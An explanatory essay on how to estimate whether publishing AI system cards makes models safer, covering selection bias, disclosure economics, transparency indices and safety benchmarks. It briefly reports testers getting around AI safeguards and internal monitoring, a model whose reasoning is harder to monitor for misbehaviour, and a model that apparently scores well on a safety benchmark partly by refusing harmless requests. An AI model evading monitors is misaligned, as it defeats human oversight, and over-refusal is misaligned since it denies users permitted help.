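# Estimating the effects of voluntary AI safety disclosure when publishers and non-publishers differ

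## What does it mean for a safety report to have an effect?

Many AI developers publish a safety report when they release a new model, describing how they tested it, what risks they found and what safeguards they added. Others publish a thin report or none. Publication counts as voluntary disclosure when no law requires it of that developer at that time (some laws now do). Simply comparing developers who publish with those who don't will not settle whether voluntary disclosure makes AI models safer. A large company with a well-staffed safety team may be more likely both to publish and to build a safe model, and it might have built the same model without publishing a report.

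Researchers in pollution control, accounting and public health have worked on this problem for much longer than anyone in AI, and their methods apply, though imperfectly, to AI developers. All of those methods require an exact definition of "the effect of publishing".

### Model cards and system cards

The practice grew out of *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine learning model come with a one- to two-page record called a model card. Their template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They wrote two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiling faces and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Their main worry was uneven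 performance, such as face recognition that failed more often on darker-skinned women, so they wanted test results broken down by group. They said little about dangerous capabilities. According to *EvalCards* (2025), the template includes ethical considerations but has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

A chatbot includes filters, usage rules and monitoring for abuse as well as a model, and a system card covers all of these. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, distinguished system cards from model cards in this way in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Model cards are often shorter, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies often use the earlier term "model card" for the same documents, and that the contents overlap. In current usage, a system card is a developer's public report on the tests, risks and safeguards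 of a released AI model or product.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent example of a safety report. It rates the model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on the company's own scale, and gives results for harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse) and malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other outside content. It also describes the security controls on OpenAI's internal use of the model, and reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for catching misbehaviour than its predecessor's was. Such reports have become much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in the card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

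We know less about who reads these documents than about who is meant to. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind engineers, rival developers, policymakers, organisations choosing a model, and people affected by the model's decisions. In public comments to NTIA, Mozilla said that cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations, while a group of Berkeley researchers complained that long cards were not serving users or affected people. Specialists do read them closely. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with OpenAI's and Google's, and finds that some headline results depended on internal test methods or on configurations that the public cannot use.

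### Three things a report could change

Publishing could change the developer's conduct. A company that expects to publish its test results may run more tests, or fix a weakness before anyone reads about it. This was part of the original idea, and *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the nine sections as a way to encourage more responsible practice during development. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for reports on models that companies use internally, in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They argue for the effect but do not measure it, and their most concrete examples involve private access. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United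 States found ways around non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies then strengthened them. These cases are weak evidence about publication by itself, because a public report doesn't give anyone that kind of access.

A report could also change what other people do. A hospital might choose a different model, or a regulator might open an inquiry. Rivals might copy a safeguard, or improve their own because, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, they want to look "best in class". The effect on rivals is hard to measure. If a non-publisher reads a competitor's card and adopts the same protections, its model becomes safer too, so the gap between the two companies shrinks even though publication did more good than if the rival had ignored the card.

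A safety report can also change what outsiders believe. Charnock and colleagues count greater trust as a benefit, partly because disclosure leaves a record against which people can check later claims. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust, since many of the relevant details are confidential and outsiders have reason to be sceptical of companies that check their own work. Publishing can raise trust without changing how risky the model is, which is an effect, but not the one its advocates intend.

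Each of these effects needs its own measure. A survey can measure trust but not safeguards. One usable measure of the model's own safety is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Developers already publish similar figures. Anthropic (2026) ran 61 harmful coding requests ten times each on its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 and reported that it refused 84.3%, against 66.6% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. If every failure to refuse counts as compliance, the harmful compliance rate on that test fell from about 33% to about 16%.

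### Two outcomes for every developer

A developer's model will have some harmful compliance rate Y₁ if the developer publishes a safety report and some rate Y₀ if it does not. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Imbens and Rubin (2010) explain in *Causal Inference* that only one of them occurs, because the developer takes only one of the two actions. The other is the counterfactual, the rate the model would have had if the same developer had made the other choice. The effect of publishing on this developer is Y₁ − Y₀, which nobody can observe directly. The definition also holds other developers' choices fixed. Otherwise, a developer's rate could depend on which of its rivals had published, and it would have many potential outcomes instead of two.

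Since researchers can't measure individual effects, they estimate averages. The effect on publishers (textbooks call it the "average treatment effect on the treated") is the average difference between publishers' outcomes and the outcomes they would have had without publishing. It covers only the developers who chose to publish. The effect may differ for the remaining developers if someone made them publish. A small company with no safety staff might learn a great deal from writing its first report, or it might fill in a template and change nothing.

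The textbook chapter *Causal Inference and Experimentation* lists the share of their budgets that imaginary villages would spend on water sanitation with and without a woman as village head. We can see both figures for each village only because the villages are hypothetical. The eight developers below are also hypothetical, so we can see each one's rate with and without a safety report. A lower rate means a safer model.

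| Developer | Size | Publishes? | Rate if it publishes (Y₁) | Rate if it does not (Y₀) | Rate an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Yes | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| B | Large | Yes | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| C | Large | Yes | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| D | Small | Yes | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| **Average, A to D** | | | **10%** | **15%** | **10%** |
| E | Large | No | Not specified | 13% | 13% |
| F | Small | No | Not specified | 49% | 49% |
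| G | Small | No | Not specified | 49% | 49% |
| H | Small | No | Not specified | 49% | 49% |
| **Average, E to H** | | | **Not specified** | **40%** | **40%** |

The observed rate of harmful compliance averages 10% among publishers and 40% among non-publishers, a raw gap of −30 percentage points. The publishers would have averaged 15% without publishing, so their reports lowered their rate by 5 points. The other 25 points are the difference that would have existed between the two groups if neither had published. Attributing the whole gap to publishing would wrongly imply that it cuts harmful compliance by three quarters.

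The general result takes two lines. Start from the raw gap, then subtract and add back the same quantity, the rate that publishers would have had without publishing:

Raw gap = Avg(Y₁ among publishers) − Avg(Y₀ among non-publishers)

= {Avg(Y₁ among publishers) − Avg(Y₀ among publishers)} + {Avg(Y₀ among publishers) − Avg(Y₀ among non-publishers)}

The term in the first pair of braces is the effect on publishers. The term in the second is the selection bias, the part of the gap between publishers and non-publishers that would exist even if nobody had published. With the invented numbers, the sum is (10 − 15) + (15 − 40) = −5 + (−25) = −30.

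The bias can also make publishers look worse. Suppose companies mostly published after a scandal, and that without reports their rates would have been 10 points worse than everyone else's. With the same helpful effect of −5, the raw gap would be +5, and publishing would look harmful. In either case, the observer knows the publishers' actual rate and the non-publishers' rate (10 and 40 in the table), but not the rate publishers would have had without reports (15). Every method for separating the effect from the bias is ultimately a way of estimating that missing rate.

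### Selection into publishing and missing results

Every developer in the table has a measured rate, but real non-publishers often have none, because developers' test results usually appear in their system cards. This second problem, missing data, is easy to confuse with selection bias because both arise from the decision not to publish, but fixing one may not fix the other.

Suppose that an independent laboratory runs the same test on all eight models. No results are missing, but the raw gap is still −30 points, 25 of which have nothing to do with publishing. Now suppose instead that a lottery decides which developers publish, and that test results appear only in the published reports. The lottery removes any systematic difference between the groups, but there are no results for the non-publishers to compare with. Partly missing results can be worse than a blank column, because they look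 usable. If E is the only non-publisher that discloses its rate, the non-publishers' average appears to be 13% and the gap shrinks from −30 to −3, even though none of the models has changed.

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) cautions that missing documentation does not imply missing safeguards. The paper describes a search for tests related to child safety and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the public cards of 14 widely used image and video generators. Among the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on the subject. A safety score that gives zero to developers who publish nothing treats missing documentation as missing safeguards, so it rates publishers as safer by definition, regardless of how their models behave.

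### Which report, and instead of what?

So far we have treated publishing as a yes-or-no matter, but who counts as a publisher depends on what counts as a report. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found a model card of some kind for 498 of them, but safety-specific fields for only 376. Counting any card as a report leaves two non-publishers, while requiring safety content leaves 124. Even the stricter definition is lenient, since Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers and don't describe the tests behind them.

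A report's effect also depends on when it comes out. A card published on release day can inform a customer's first decision, and the deadline may push the developer to fix a flaw before launch. A card published months later can do neither for that model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records Google's plan at the time to publish one detailed technical report per model family, with the next due only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google regarded the version then in use as a "preview", so whether it was a publisher that month depends on the definition. Reports also change after publication. OpenAI released the Astra card on 3 September 2026, and by the end of the month had corrected a set of health-related test scores, revised the alignment section, and added appendices on other products. If a study takes its date from the first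 version and its contents from the last, it will describe information that readers didn't have on release day.

Reports also differ in depth. The Future of Life Institute counted 31.5 pages in OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models, including 7 on safety evaluations and 16 on frontier risks, meaning the most dangerous capabilities. Another card in the same comparison had 14.5 pages, including 2 on safety evaluations and 1 on frontier risks. Sometimes a company publishes both a long and a short report on the same model. OpenAI released a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), on the same day as the full Astra card, and Anthropic keeps summaries of its system cards on a separate website. Both versions draw on the same testing, so the choice between them probably affects readers more than it affects the developer's conduct. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company that publishes only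 a thin card because it ran few tests.

Each version of publishing has its own effect, and an average can hide the differences. In another set of four publishers, two might have detailed reports that lower harmful compliance by 8 points and two might have thin reports that lower it by 2, compared with no report. The average effect on these publishers is again −5 points, though none of the four has an effect of that size. If the effects are the same for every developer, moving from a thin report to a detailed one lowers harmful compliance by another 6 points. A regulator would want to know this before requiring more detailed reports from companies that already publish, but can't learn it from a comparison that groups all publishers together.

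## Why do some developers publish and others not?

Selection bias can make publishers look better or worse than they are, depending on why they publish. Economists have studied the choice to disclose since the early 1980s, mostly for firms that know more about their products than their customers do. They start from an argument that almost every firm will choose to disclose.

### Unravelling

When sellers can prove their quality at no cost, those with above-average quality gain by disclosing it, because customers who hear nothing assume average quality. Once those sellers have disclosed, the average among the silent ones is lower, so the best of them now have a reason to disclose too. Grossman and Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and Jin sets it out in this form in *Competition and disclosure incentives* (2005).

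Five imaginary developers have models with harmful compliance rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Customers know these five rates but not which developer has which. Reports are truthful and free to publish, and every developer wants customers to think its rate is low.

| Rates of the developers still silent | Rate customers assume for each of them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 30% | The developers at 10% and 20% |
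| 30%, 40%, 50% | 40% | The developer at 30% |
| 40%, 50% | 45% | The developer at 40% |
| 50% | 50% | Nobody |

The developer at 50% gains nothing by publishing, but customers can infer its rate from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. If it ran to completion among AI developers, only the worst in the industry would not publish, and a researcher would have just that one non-publisher to compare with the others.

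Disclosure in real markets falls well short of this. Before a 1990 US law on nutrition labels, many salad dressing makers disclosed nothing about fat, and Jin notes that those who did disclose had relatively healthy products. These sellers behaved as the theory predicts, but the rest did not follow them. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats why unravelling fails as one of the main theoretical questions about disclosure.

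### What stops the unravelling

One reason is that disclosure can be costly, for instance because rivals can use the information. Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that firms then disclose only results better than some threshold. Jovanovic had reached a similar result for sellers in 1982. Suppose publishing hurts each of the five developers as much as having customers think its rate is 12 points higher. If everyone starts out silent, customers assume 30%, and only the developer at 10% gains enough to publish. Customers then assume 35% for the other four, so the developer at 20% publishes too. The remaining three average 40%. The developer at 30% would gain only 10 points by publishing, less than the 12 it would lose, so it stays silent, as do the two with higher rates.

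The publishers in this example average 15% and the non-publishers 40%. That gap of −25 points equals the selection bias among the eight developers in the earlier table, and it arises even though no report has changed any model. Customers also learn less from a developer's silence, because they can no longer tell a developer at 30% from one at 50%.

AI companies say they withhold some information because it is commercially sensitive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how much they reveal about their main models and recorded their reasons for withholding information. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could expose trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic said that the information requested by 27 of the index's 100 items was proprietary. These concerns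 apply more clearly to training methods than to safety test results, although a full description of a safeguard might help someone get around it.

Unravelling can also fail when disclosure is free, if outsiders don't know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Dye made this argument in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there are now ten developers, two at each of the five rates, and only one of each pair has tested its model. A developer that has run no test cannot prove that it has no results. The tested developers at 10%, 20% and 30% publish. The other seven stay silent. Five of them ran no test and average 30%, and the other two tested at 40% and 50%. Customers can't tell these seven apart, so they assume about 34% for each. The tested developers at 40% and 50% therefore do better by staying silent than by publishing.

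Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models could do, but only 4 published results from pre-release risk tests when they released their models. They point out that good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. The other nine companies may have found something bad, or may not have tested for risks before release. Some may have shared results privately with a government. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes voluntary commitments and recent laws as increasingly focused on private disclosure.

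In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm has information, but AI developers decide whether to test. If a developer expects outsiders to demand any result it has, it may prefer not to run the test. Expecting to publish could therefore reduce testing, whereas advocates of system cards hope it will increase testing.

Unravelling also depends on customers noticing when a firm stays silent and drawing the right conclusion. Jin lists several other assumptions, including that customers know the range of quality on offer and that disclosure tells them nothing unwelcome about the whole product category. A cigarette maker with a less addictive brand, for example, may keep quiet about it because the comparison would remind smokers that all cigarettes are addictive. The economists Hotz and Xiao show that a firm with a high-quality product may also stay silent, even when disclosure is free, if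 better-informed customers would shop around more and force prices down. Where these motives are common, some non-publishers have good products, and the quality gap between publishers and non-publishers is smaller than the simple theory implies.

### From motives to the direction of the bias

The sign of the bias follows from a short identity. Let P equal 1 for a developer that publishes and 0 for one that does not, let p be the share of developers that publish, and let Y₀ be, as before, the harmful compliance rate a developer's model would have without a report. Then

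Selection bias = Cov(Y₀, P) / [p(1 − p)]

The denominator is always positive, so the bias has the same sign as the covariance. In the earlier table of eight developers, half publish and the covariance is −6.25 points, so the bias is −6.25 / 0.25 = −25 points. A motive for publishing therefore creates bias only to the extent that developers with that motive tend to have an unusually high or low Y₀.

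When developers publish because they have good news, publishers have low values of Y₀ and the bias is negative, which makes publishing look better for safety than it is. The bias is probably also negative when developers decide based on cost, if the companies that can easily afford a report also have larger safety teams. The link between being able to afford a report and having a larger safety team is an assumption about the industry that a study would have to check.

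In the earlier example of companies that publish after a scandal, the bias was positive. That holds only if those companies would still have had worse models without their reports, which may not be true. Y₀ is the rate a company would have had after the scandal if it had not published, which may differ from its rate before the scandal. After a public failure, a company would probably repair its model whether or not it published. If those repairs bring its rate level with its rivals', the bias is zero. Comparing the company's model with its own earlier model would then attribute to the report an improvement that would have happened anyway.

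Some developers may publish to avert regulation. This also makes the bias positive if the developers with the riskiest models have the most to fear from a new law and are therefore more likely to publish. If the threat of regulation is the same for every developer, this motive does not link risk to publication. Researchers have examined a related motive, the hope of lighter enforcement, in the 33/50 program, a voluntary US scheme for cutting toxic pollution.

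Some companies publish mainly to sell. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the GovAI FactSheet, a 23-question form that AI vendors complete for US state and local governments. They interviewed 19 people at vendors and public agencies and analysed 39 completed forms. Vendors often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. They withheld details because they worried about legal risk, competitors and how readers would interpret the answers, and they had little incentive to say more. Completing the form has also become a condition for joining the coalition behind it or selling to its members, so disclosure is only loosely voluntary. If publication depends mostly on a company's interest in a particular market, it may be only weakly related to Y₀, and the bias could be small, in either direction.

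Companies in the same industry can publish for different reasons, and the resulting biases can cancel out. Suppose that, without their reports, two publishers with good news would have had rates of 15% and two others recovering from scandals would have had rates of 45%, while the non-publishers average 30%. The publishers would also have averaged 30%, so the bias is zero and the raw gap happens to give the right answer. If one of the scandal-hit companies stops publishing the next year, the two averages no longer match and the raw gap is biased.

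### Health plans that withdrew their scores

US health insurance offers direct evidence on which organizations choose not to disclose. Health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that limit patients to contracted doctors, faced wide criticism for poor service in the early 1990s, and Congress considered legislation. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), an independent non-profit, began to accredit HMOs in 1991. From 1996 it also invited them to release standard quality scores, such as rates of child immunisation and breast cancer screening. Both forms of disclosure were voluntary.

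In the NCQA's databases for 1997 to 1999, plans with low scores were more likely to stop releasing them than plans with high scores. Of the 329 plans that released scores in 1997, 161 (49%) withdrew the next year. The odds of withdrawal were 3.6 times as high for plans in the lowest third of scores as for those in the highest third (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 7.0). In 1999, 67 of the 292 plans that had released scores the year before withdrew, and the odds ratio was 5.7 (2.7 to 17.7). Both ratios are adjusted for plan type and data collection method.

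This is unusually good evidence of selection because the scores came first, so withdrawal cannot have caused them. But poor scores do not explain every withdrawal. A third of 329 is about 110, so even if every plan in the lowest third had withdrawn in 1998, about 50 of the withdrawals would have come from plans with middling or good scores.

A simple comparison of health plans that release data with plans that don't is harder to interpret. The Commonwealth Fund, which paid for such a study by Thompson and colleagues, reported that plans that released their data tended to provide better care. It said the correlation was so strong that buyers should avoid plans that did not release theirs. This is sensible advice for a buyer, who only needs to predict quality, but the correlation does not show whether a regulator would improve care at the other plans by forcing them to release their scores.

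Jin used data on 901 HMOs from 1991 to 1998 to study which plans disclosed. Disclosing plans tended to be larger and older, and more often belonged to a chain. In 1998 only 173 of 647 plans took part in the public release of scores, but those 173 had 49% of all HMO patients. Size could therefore confound comparisons between plans that disclosed and plans that didn't.

Fees alone do not explain why some health plans did not release their scores. Accreditation cost a plan $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation, while the NCQA charged nothing to take part in the release of scores. Yet more plans sought accreditation (36% in 1998) than released their scores (27%). To release scores, plans still had to pay for systems to collect the data. They may also have preferred a single grade to detailed figures, because the figures would make a weakness easier to find.

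Jin found that an HMO with one additional competitor was about 10% less likely to apply for accreditation at any given time. Markets with many HMOs were more likely to have at least one that disclosed, but less likely to have all of them disclose. She concludes that HMOs used disclosure to set themselves apart from rivals, but cautions that her results are correlations and that the HMOs that disclosed may have moved into less crowded markets.

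Even within this one industry, the direction of the bias can depend on which outcome a study measures. Plans that applied for accreditation were more likely to serve areas with high rates of diabetes, smoking and excess weight. A study that judged plans by their patients' health could therefore make accredited plans look worse, even though the plans with low quality scores were the ones that withdrew. Similarly, an AI developer with many users may have more reported incidents than a small rival but a lower harmful compliance rate.

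### Who discloses in AI

AI has no equivalent of the NCQA's scores. The closest thing to a record of which companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues checked each company against 100 yes-or-no items about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The score measures disclosure, so a high score does not imply a safe model.

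The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven prepared their own reports. The researchers wrote reports for six more, including Anthropic and xAI, mostly from public information, for a total of 13 scored companies. The others declined or did not reply. One said it was not an AI developer, another that its staff were too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The mean score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored lowest, at 14.

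Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not. Some of that difference arises because staff can add information that no outsider could find. To see how much, Wan and colleagues looked at six items based on information that is public by nature, such as the terms of use. Companies that had written reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these items, and the rest averaged 3.5. The companies that wrote reports were more open to begin with, but by much less than the total scores suggest.

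The averages below come from the individual scores. Open-weight developers let others download their models. Companies can sign the EU Code of Practice as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The last column excludes IBM because its score is so high.

| Group | Companies | Average score | Average without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight main model | 5 | 50 | 39 |
| Closed main model | 8 | 35 | 35 |
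| Sells mainly to businesses | 4 | 68 | 59 |
| Sells to businesses and consumers | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Sells mainly to consumers | 2 | 23 | 23 |
| Signed the EU Code, at least in part | 8 | 45 | 38 |
| Did not sign | 5 | 34 | 34 |

Without IBM, the advantage of open-weight developers shrinks from 15 points to 4, and the advantage of the Code's signatories shrinks from 11 to 4. Only the difference by type of customer remains large, and it then depends on three companies: AI21 Labs, Amazon and Writer. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build on it.

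The Code came out midway through the 2025 scoring, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not yet changed how much companies disclosed. If they are right, the whole 11-point gap comes from selection.

Wealth does not explain the scores either. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI can all afford to write a long report, but scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little benefit in a very good one.

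Writer scored 72 overall and OpenAI 35, but only ten of the 100 items concern the model's risks and the safeguards built into it. Of those, OpenAI satisfied three of the five on risks and four of the five on safeguards, while Writer satisfied two of each. Using the total score to identify publishers of safety information would therefore rank these two companies in the wrong order.

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, partly because the companies in the index changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged about 22. Without them, the 2025 mean would have been 49. Nine companies had scores in both years. AI21 Labs fell slightly, to 66, and the other eight changed as follows.

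| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average** | **52.9** | **47.1** | **−5.8** |

(Wan and colleagues also give lower 2025 figures for Anthropic and Meta, 43 and 28, but the ones in the table agree with the published mean.)

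These eight fell by about 6 points on average, a third of the headline drop, but not all of that fall necessarily reflects a change in conduct. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between the two editions, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for, so it could lose the point without changing what it disclosed. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and Mistral's main model changed from open-weight to closed.

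Some companies did become less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and stopped disclosing the list of prohibited behaviours it had given for Llama 2. These examples are better evidence of changed conduct than the fall in the mean, but they don't show how large the change was across the industry.

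Disclosure is rarer still for AI agents, products that use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing software. The AI Agent Index, which covers 30 prominent agents and information available up to the end of 2025, found agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from third-party tests for 23. All four cards came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which also make the models that most of the other agents run on. A company that builds an agent on one of those models can point to the model's card and publish nothing about its own product, so whether it counts as a non-publisher depends on whether a study covers models or products.

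Companies that sell to businesses were the most open in the Transparency Index, but most of that index's items have nothing to do with safety. In the Agent Index, agents designed for businesses lacked 63% of the safety information that the researchers looked for, compared with 43% for chat agents. A researcher predicting which developers publish system cards therefore cannot assume that traits associated with openness in general also predict openness about safety.

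## Which safety outcomes can be measured for both groups?

Figures on a model's safety usually come from its system card, and publishing that card is the disclosure under study, so non-publishers often have no figures to compare. Even two publishers' figures may not be comparable, because one company may test with easier requests or use a looser definition of refusal than the other. Comparing publishers with non-publishers therefore requires an outcome that an outside party measures in the same way for both groups.

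### Who gets tested

Outsiders do a good deal of testing, but they don't spread it evenly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 183 later sources. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties, 13 entirely from developers, and 18 from developers who tested both their own models and other companies'. The researchers scored each report or source from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context) on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups, privacy, environmental cost, financial cost, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content.

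Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62. This gap probably overstates the difference in quality. A release report scored zero on every topic it left out, whereas the researchers found most third-party sources by searching for evaluations of the topics being scored.

Third parties can make up for a developer's silence. Mistral's own reports averaged only 0.32, but the researchers counted 112 third-party evaluations of how its models handle sensitive content. OpenAI had 263, DeepSeek 43 and Z.ai 19. AI21 Labs had none, although it was among the more open companies in the Transparency Index. Reuel and colleagues think that this attention mainly follows popularity. If so, a study limited to developers with third-party results will lose many small companies, and small companies may make up much of the non-publishing group. (Statistical treatments of missing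 outcomes come later.)

Outsiders cannot measure some outcomes. Only about 12% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and third parties had almost nothing on it, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. Such an outcome can be measured only for companies that disclose it, so it cannot be used to compare them with companies that don't. The study also left out subjects such as biosecurity, so its counts don't measure how well outsiders cover the most dangerous capabilities.

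### Shared safety tests

The most direct solution is for one independent body to run the same test on everyone's models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this with AILuminate (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025). MLCommons has written over 24,000 prompts per language, in 12 hazard categories that range from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. Half the prompts are public, for practice. The official test uses the other half, which is kept private to make it harder for developers to train their models on the exact questions. Version 1.0, still the current safety test in mid-2026, covers only single exchanges, so it misses harm that builds up over a long conversation.

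The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems from 2024, by seven developers. None of the systems is from xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which were among the least open companies in the Transparency Index, so the results omit some of the developers most important for comparing publishers with non-publishers.

Test settings can change a model's grade. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B each earned "Fair" through Mistral's ordinary programming interface and "Good" with a filter on their output. If a researcher tests a publisher's product with its filters on and a non-publisher's model with none, the filter's benefit will look like an effect of publishing a report. This mistake is easy to make because anyone can run an open-weight model without safeguards, while outsiders can reach a closed model only through the company's own service and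 may not be able to switch off its safeguards.

AILuminate's grades are also coarse. A system earns "Good" if its share of violating responses is between half and one and a half times that of a reference system, so one system can fail three times as often as another and get the same grade. In the earlier table of eight developers, publishers averaged 10% and would have averaged 15% without their reports. If the reference system fails 12% of the time, both rates earn "Good", and the grades don't show the effect of publishing.

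MLCommons is also drafting a test of resistance to jailbreaks. Of the 39 systems in the *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 earned a lower grade under attack than without one. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so readers can't match these results to publishers and non-publishers.

Several academic benchmarks cover more recent models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine companies, collects scores from four of these benchmarks, all retrieved in May 2026. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful, biased and over-cautious answers. AIR-Bench consists of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. TrustLLM covers six qualities, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) averages six tests, including tests of lying under pressure and resistance to attacks on AI agents.

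| Company and model tested | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
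| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Meta's Muse Spark has no score on any of the four benchmarks. AIR-Bench comes closest to measuring the harmful compliance rate, since its score is the share of requests that the model refuses. If every request not refused counts as compliance, GPT-5.5 complied with about 7% of harmful requests and Mistral Large with about 60%.

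Alibaba has the best HELM Safety score and Z.ai the best AIR-Bench score, although neither has published a safety framework and the institute's experts gave both an F for risk assessment. But Z.ai's model had the lowest score of the eight (0.46) on XSTest, a HELM test of whether models refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. This suggests that it does well on AIR-Bench partly by refusing too much.

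Some of the differences in the table come from how the scores were combined. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, the HELM test of social bias. A model that answered these three-option questions at random would get about a third right, so a zero probably means that the answers were in the wrong format or that the run failed. Gemini's average of 0.87 leaves out the zero, but Mistral's average of 0.67 includes its BBQ score of 0.14. The 20-point gap between the two companies shrinks to about 3 points if both averages include BBQ, and to about 7 if neither does. Gemini's overall AIR-Bench score of 0.77 is also a problem, because it is lower than all four of the category scores listed beneath it (0.81 to 0.85). Anyone who uses these figures should recalculate them from the original results.

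### Safety scores and general capability

A more capable model may score better on a safety test simply because it understands the questions better. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Ren and colleagues (2024) found many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected general capability.

Safety scores that rise with general capability can mislead in this comparison, because publishers may also have the more capable models. Suppose a model's safety score rises by 1 point for every 2 points of general capability, and publishers' models are 20 points more capable on average. Publishers would then average 10 points higher on safety even if every company had trained its model to refuse in the same way.

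No one seems to have repeated Ren and colleagues' study on 2026 models. The CAIS tests partly address the problem, since the Future of Life Institute describes them as having a low correlation with capability. The last column of the table is therefore the least exposed to this bias, although the correlation may be higher among new models than it was among older ones.

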